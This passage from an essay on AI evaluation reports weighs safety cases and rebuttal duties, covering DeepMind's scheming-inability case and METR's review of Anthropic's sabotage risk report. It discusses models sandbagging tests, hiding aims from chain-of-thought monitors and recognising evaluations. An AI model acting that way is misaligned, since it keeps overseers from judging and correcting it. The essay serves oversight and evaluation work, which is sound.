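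The 99.9% score establishes that some system built on Astra can solve nearly all the puzzles. The 62.7% does not refute this, because it only reflects weaker elicitation. It is, however, the right figure for judging whether Astra is better than another company's model, because the foundation can run every model with the same standard harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's standard score is a mistake.

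### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to get round the faults of single benchmarks by pooling many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explained the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

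1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still appear on one scale, as long as other models' results link their tests.

On this scale GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts that GPT-5 will score 50% and Astra about 85%. For an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, it predicts 98.2% and 99.7%, so a saturated test gives little information about which model is better.

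The index is a form of aggregate weighing. If Astra did badly on one benchmark, its estimated capability would fall somewhat, but nobody would have to explain the bad result before using the index. This is sensible for a claim about overall progress but less so for one about a particular skill, because a single number can hide that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at something else. Pooling also doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share, so if contamination raises scores on most of them, it raises the index too.

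The index also shows roughly how quickly results go out of date. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 150, that would take the best model from 50% to 80% in one year. Progress on a particular test can be much faster. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

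A claim in March that no model could solve these puzzles was correct for the models of the time but would have been wrong by October. A verified success is less likely to go out of date, because one system still solved the puzzles even if others later fail. Studies of people go out of date quickly whatever they find, because recruiting participants and analysing the results takes months. Hong and colleagues published their trial more than half a year after the release of the models they tested.

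## Which rule evaluation reports on AI should follow

Companies have to decide whether to release an AI system long before anyone settles disputes like these. Some support the decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One leading method for writing safety cases includes a rebuttal requirement close to the strict form. Most published test scores come with so little detail that a reader could hardly apply either rule.

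### One open doubt is enough

Engineers have written structured safety cases since the 1970s, including for nuclear systems. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a more demanding version. Case writers divide the main claim into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". The writers then search for defeaters, using Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The case succeeds only if they have attended to every doubt they identified and "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion".

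The doubts described in that last phrase are credible and material, so they meet both tests from the moderate form of the rebuttal requirement. But the duty to attend to every identified doubt is broader, because it includes doubts that wouldn't change the conclusion.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks. A developer can deal with a defeater in three ways:

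- Refute it, by showing with evidence that it is mistaken.
- Concede it, and change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies.
- Accept it as a *residual doubt*, after assessing how much harm it could lead to and how likely that harm is. Only minor doubts qualify.

Until the developer has done one of these, the claim that the defeater targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main one. This is the strict form of the rebuttal requirement, applied to any objection, not only to published results. The third option keeps the requirement workable because a developer can accept a small risk even if it can't refute the objection. It is also the easiest option to abuse, since the people who decide that a doubt is minor may be the ones who want to release the system.

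Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a probability on the conclusion, using a small part of the argument, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring that detects the attack within one day, staff who revise the safety case within five more, and managers who switch the model off within another one. They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90% to these three claims and four supporting assumptions, and multiplying all seven gives only 17%. For the result to reach 95%, each would have to be about 99.3% certain, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

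Multiplying also makes thorough work look bad, because every extra claim adds some doubt. A developer who states an assumption gets a lower number than one who leaves it unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check whether the argument is sound before asking how probable its conclusion is, and they usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact probabilities.

### Which doubt to tackle first

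A long safety case can attract dozens of objections, so Barrett and colleagues suggest an order for investigating them:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument.
2. Then take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes could make other work useless.
3. Give each of the rest a score, which is its probability of being right plus its impact, divided by the effort of resolving it. Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the developer can weight them.

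Impact means how much confidence in the main claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater. In the example, one defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. With made-up inputs of 0.75 for probability, 0.08 for impact and 0.6 for effort, it scores 1.38. The other defeater, that managers under pressure might not switch the model off, scores 0.85, so the developer should investigate the unnoticed attacks first.

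The first two steps are sensible, but the formula adds probability to impact, so a defeater that is probably right can rank first even if it makes no difference. The first defeater would score 1.25 even with an impact of zero. Multiplying probability by impact would reduce that score to zero, and would still rank the first defeater above the second in the original example, with scores of about 0.10 and 0.02. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to test how much the ranking depends on the weights, and a larger weight on impact would reduce the problem.

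The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues got theirs by asking 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing different roles. Each could revise its estimates after seeing the others'. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, and its answers barely changed across ten runs. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. But the stability of the panel's answers is weak evidence that they are right, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

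### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the safety case externally using Assurance 2.0 and reported on the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

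Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The team then worked out how such a model might cause severe harm, instead of starting from DeepMind's account. Two members went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

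The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. From this premise, DeepMind had inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

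DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike's loss meets that threshold, though Knight Capital's doesn't, and one example is enough to refute the premise as worded. DeepMind could restrict the premise to deliberate harm, since CrowdStrike caused its crashes by accident. But if a damaging change can get past ordinary checks by accident, someone could probably get one past them on purpose, so DeepMind would need evidence for the narrower premise too.

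Two of the reviewers then tried to weigh DeepMind's test results by *confirmation theory*, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The score is 0 if the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and 1 if the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. In the earlier example, the evaluator's set-up would reveal an ability 60% of the time. A failed test therefore gives the claim that the model lacks the ability a score of (1 − 0.4)/(1 + 0.4), or 0.43, which is the likelihood ratio of 2.5 on a different scale.

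The reviewers decided not to publish such numbers for DeepMind's tests because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and most of the dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead, they rated the evidence in words, as "moderate confirmation" that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use. They said "the outputs were not directly useful", but they valued the exercise because it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, and they recommend it if there is time.

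That verdict seems a little harsh. The two ratings show that much of the support disappears between the test and the real world, so DeepMind knows what sort of evidence to collect next. But the attempt is a warning to anyone who hopes to replace argument about AI safety with a calculation, because two people working for weeks on a single case could not produce numbers that their team was willing to publish.

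The review ended with a long list of gaps. DeepMind had openly listed several defeaters itself, but hadn't estimated the risks they left or explained why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for not proving that the model hadn't been *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests. That objection undercuts every test of inability, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't answer it. But proof is too much to ask, and evidence that makes sandbagging improbable should be enough.

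There are two reasons for caution about the verdict. Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, helped design and write up the review, and some of its complaints are that DeepMind's argument doesn't follow that method's format. The reviewers also applied the standards for deciding whether to release a system, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for that purpose or published it as research. This matters because unresolved defeaters, though quite normal in research, are a serious fault in a case used to decide on release.

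### METR asks for more detail

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with much better access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the unredacted report and an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

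METR graded each of its disagreements by severity. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a *significant* one creates real uncertainty about some claim without affecting the conclusion, and a *critical* one is likely to affect it. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, and the final review has 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. None is critical, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic published the report with these disagreements unresolved and agreed to link to METR's review.

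The most valuable exchange concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them, and people who monitor its reasoning will then learn less. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

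METR also tested Anthropic's argument when it reviewed the company's later risk reports in March and May 2026. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead makes its own assessment. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may miss a danger that the developer left out, while one who starts afresh may not engage with the developer's best reasons. The DeepMind reviewers tried to avoid both problems by first analysing the dangers themselves and then comparing their analysis with the developer's, which is good practice when there is time.

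### Reports with no argument to attack

Other reports collect evidence instead of defending a particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of researchers, synthesises the published literature, much as the climate panel does. A scale that rates evidence and agreement separately would suit it better than a list of defeaters. Its writers don't have to decide whether to release anything, so they can leave a disagreement open and describe it.

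*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) deals with individual test scores. It presents a public tool that gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The tool shows who reported each score, flags cases where two reports on the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%, and lists the differences in settings that it can find. The paper's framework for evaluators also covers how a new evaluation relates to existing ones and what differed between runs. Reuel and colleagues aim to make omissions and disagreements visible, without ranking anybody or setting a pass mark. This corresponds to the disclosure form of the rebuttal requirement.

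The tool found few disagreements, mainly because people rarely check each other's results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. How often the others conflict depends on how one counts. The tool flagged conflicts in 7.2% of the combinations with more than one reporting party, but in 94 of the 181 groups of results (51.9%) that came from more than one organisation.

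A flag doesn't necessarily mean a conflict, because the 5% threshold ignores chance. Suppose a model gets half of all questions of some kind right, and two organisations each test it on a different random set of 100. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Even when a gap is too big to be chance, the reader usually can't find the cause, because most results lack the settings used. Nearly 94% lacked the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, and nearly 96% lacked the limit on how much it could write. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these settings may be in the original publications and missing only from the databases the tool draws on.

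### Why developers should have to answer

Developers have a conflict of interest because they write the safety cases for systems that they have spent a great deal of money building and want to sell. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case for one side, and they expect a challenger with the opposite bias to correct for this. That is optimistic if the developer has more staff and data than the challenger and also makes the final decision. A defence lawyer has to respond to the prosecution in front of a judge, but a developer with no duty to answer can publish its argument and ignore the challenger's objections.

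Developers also know things that nobody else can find out. Outsiders could not have discovered how Claude Opus 4's chain of thought had been trained, however carefully they weighed the published evidence. Anthropic found its own mistake only because METR asked a question and expected a detailed reply. This seems the best argument for a duty to answer, because people can weigh only evidence that somebody has produced.

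False reassurance can also do far more harm than a needless delay. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. Release is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is safe exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. A developer who is 99.5% confident should go ahead. Suppose someone then raises an objection based on evidence that is three times as probable if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. That lowers the developer's confidence to about 98.5%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should wait.

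Evidence that weak would hardly matter in most research, but when the stakes are this high it changes the decision, so many more objections are material. Someone who weighs all the evidence will then ask for nearly as many answers as someone who applies the moderate form of the rebuttal requirement. The developer doesn't have to refute the objection, however. Independent evidence that is three times as probable if the system is safe as if it isn't would bring confidence back to 99.5%, provided the objection doesn't also undercut that evidence.

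### Why an unlimited duty would backfire

Objections are easy to produce, and AI is making it easier. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest using language models to search a safety case for defeaters. This helps developers find problems, but a competitor or an activist could use the same method to produce hundreds of plausible objections in an afternoon. If each objection leaves the main claim unsupported until someone addresses it, no safety case will be finished.

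Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers and listed 16 things a record of a defeater should contain. The person raising the defeater should give a reason, state the assumptions behind it, identify the affected part of the system and assess how serious the problem is. This is partly to "prevent frivolous challenges". The record should also keep the replies, the rejected arguments and any remaining risk, so later reviewers can see what people have already discussed. This would help enforce the principle of one answer per objection. But a language model can fill in a form, so somebody still has to judge whether the reason is any good. The team has tried the cards on two systems but hasn't yet tested them with a wider group of users.

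Confidential evidence creates another difficulty. METR can't publish Anthropic's replies to its list of assumptions. It wanted to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check its review for secrets before publication, though METR says Anthropic made no changes. Readers therefore know that Anthropic replied, but can't examine the replies as they could a published rebuttal. They have to trust METR's opinion of them, which most can reasonably do.

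Answers also take time, and results about AI quickly go out of date. METR needed about ten weeks with Anthropic's cooperation. The review of DeepMind's safety case appeared in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind's own summary document for the model. A second round of replies might well concern a model that hardly anyone still uses.

The most troubling objection is that a duty to answer contrary findings may discourage honesty. DeepMind published its argument, released its tests for others to use, and named several of its own weak points. It was then criticised for, among other faults, not having resolved those weak points. A developer that publishes nothing has no defeaters on record. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that criticism could make companies less willing to share safety cases, and they tried to keep their own criticism constructive. A constructive tone helps, but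 it would be better to hold developers responsible for objections they should have found, whether or not they published them.

Pooling is still not a good substitute. If 98% of scores come from a single source, there is usually nothing to average. When there are several results, they often measure different things, share a benchmark whose answers have leaked, or come from tests that a sandbagging model would fail in the same way. A claim that a particular system is safe usually rests on a few overlapping tests by the company that built it.

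### A middle rule, tried on Anthropic's report

A rule between these positions would require the writers of an evaluation report to disclose every contrary result and objection they know of, answer those that are credible and material, and list the doubts that remain, with their reasons for accepting them. Anthropic's pilot report is a good test case because METR's review provides an independent list of objections.

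The report does fairly well on disclosure. The disagreements are public, in a document that Anthropic agreed to link to. METR found that the redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It had asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted information about differences between models, and Anthropic added details. The main gap is that the list of replies is unpublished, so readers have only METR's description of it.

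The second part requires a judgment about each objection. For example, Anthropic cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model has limited abilities, but METR thought this was barely evidence at all. METR is credible, but its objection isn't material, because Anthropic had much better evidence of the model's limits. Under the middle rule, Anthropic has to mention the objection but doesn't have to rebut it.

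The three significant issues are harder. METR thought that the model might hide bad aims without writing them down, and that it might recognise when it was being tested, which would make tests of its behaviour less informative. METR also thought that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or tampering with the data for future models. By METR's grading, none of these issues affects the main conclusion, so none is material on its own.

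But the first two are connected. If the model can keep its aims out of its written reasoning, it can also recognise a test without mentioning it there, and both problems would weaken the same evidence. Doubts can also add up when they aren't connected. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in a conclusion and would act differently below 95%. Three doubts that each lower that confidence by two points are immaterial individually, but together they reduce it to 93%. A report should therefore assess whether its remaining doubts are material as a group. METR did form an overall judgment and still agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

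So Anthropic's report passes the second part, but only for models about as capable as Opus 4. The third part matters most here. A list of remaining doubts should include what would make each one material, such as a model that can work reliably for days or that can tell tests from real use. METR similarly urged Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. METR's review supplies much of the list that the middle rule calls for, but Anthropic itself should explain why it accepts each doubt.

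The test also shows that it matters who decides which objections are material. If Anthropic had graded the objections itself, it could have called all of them minor. Under the strict form, the nine minor issues would have left the conclusion unsupported, even though the reviewers who raised them agreed with it. Under pure weighing, METR could have lowered its confidence slightly over the chain of thought and moved on, and Anthropic might never have corrected its answer.

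Each part of the middle rule has supporters, though none of them proposes this exact combination. Reuel and colleagues support disclosure but don't require anyone to respond. Gohar and colleagues want a record of every objection, the replies to it and the risk that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby are the clearest source for the second and third parts, although they would also require developers to deal with immaterial doubts. METR applies the test of materiality in its grades but doesn't make it a general rule.

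These supporters aren't fully independent, so their agreement should count for less than that of the same number of independent supporters. Stephen Barrett worked on both the ranking proposal and the DeepMind review, Robin Bloomfield on both Assurance 2.0 and that review, and Usman Gohar on both kinds of card. What happened when METR asked about the chain of thought is better evidence for the middle rule, but it is a single case.
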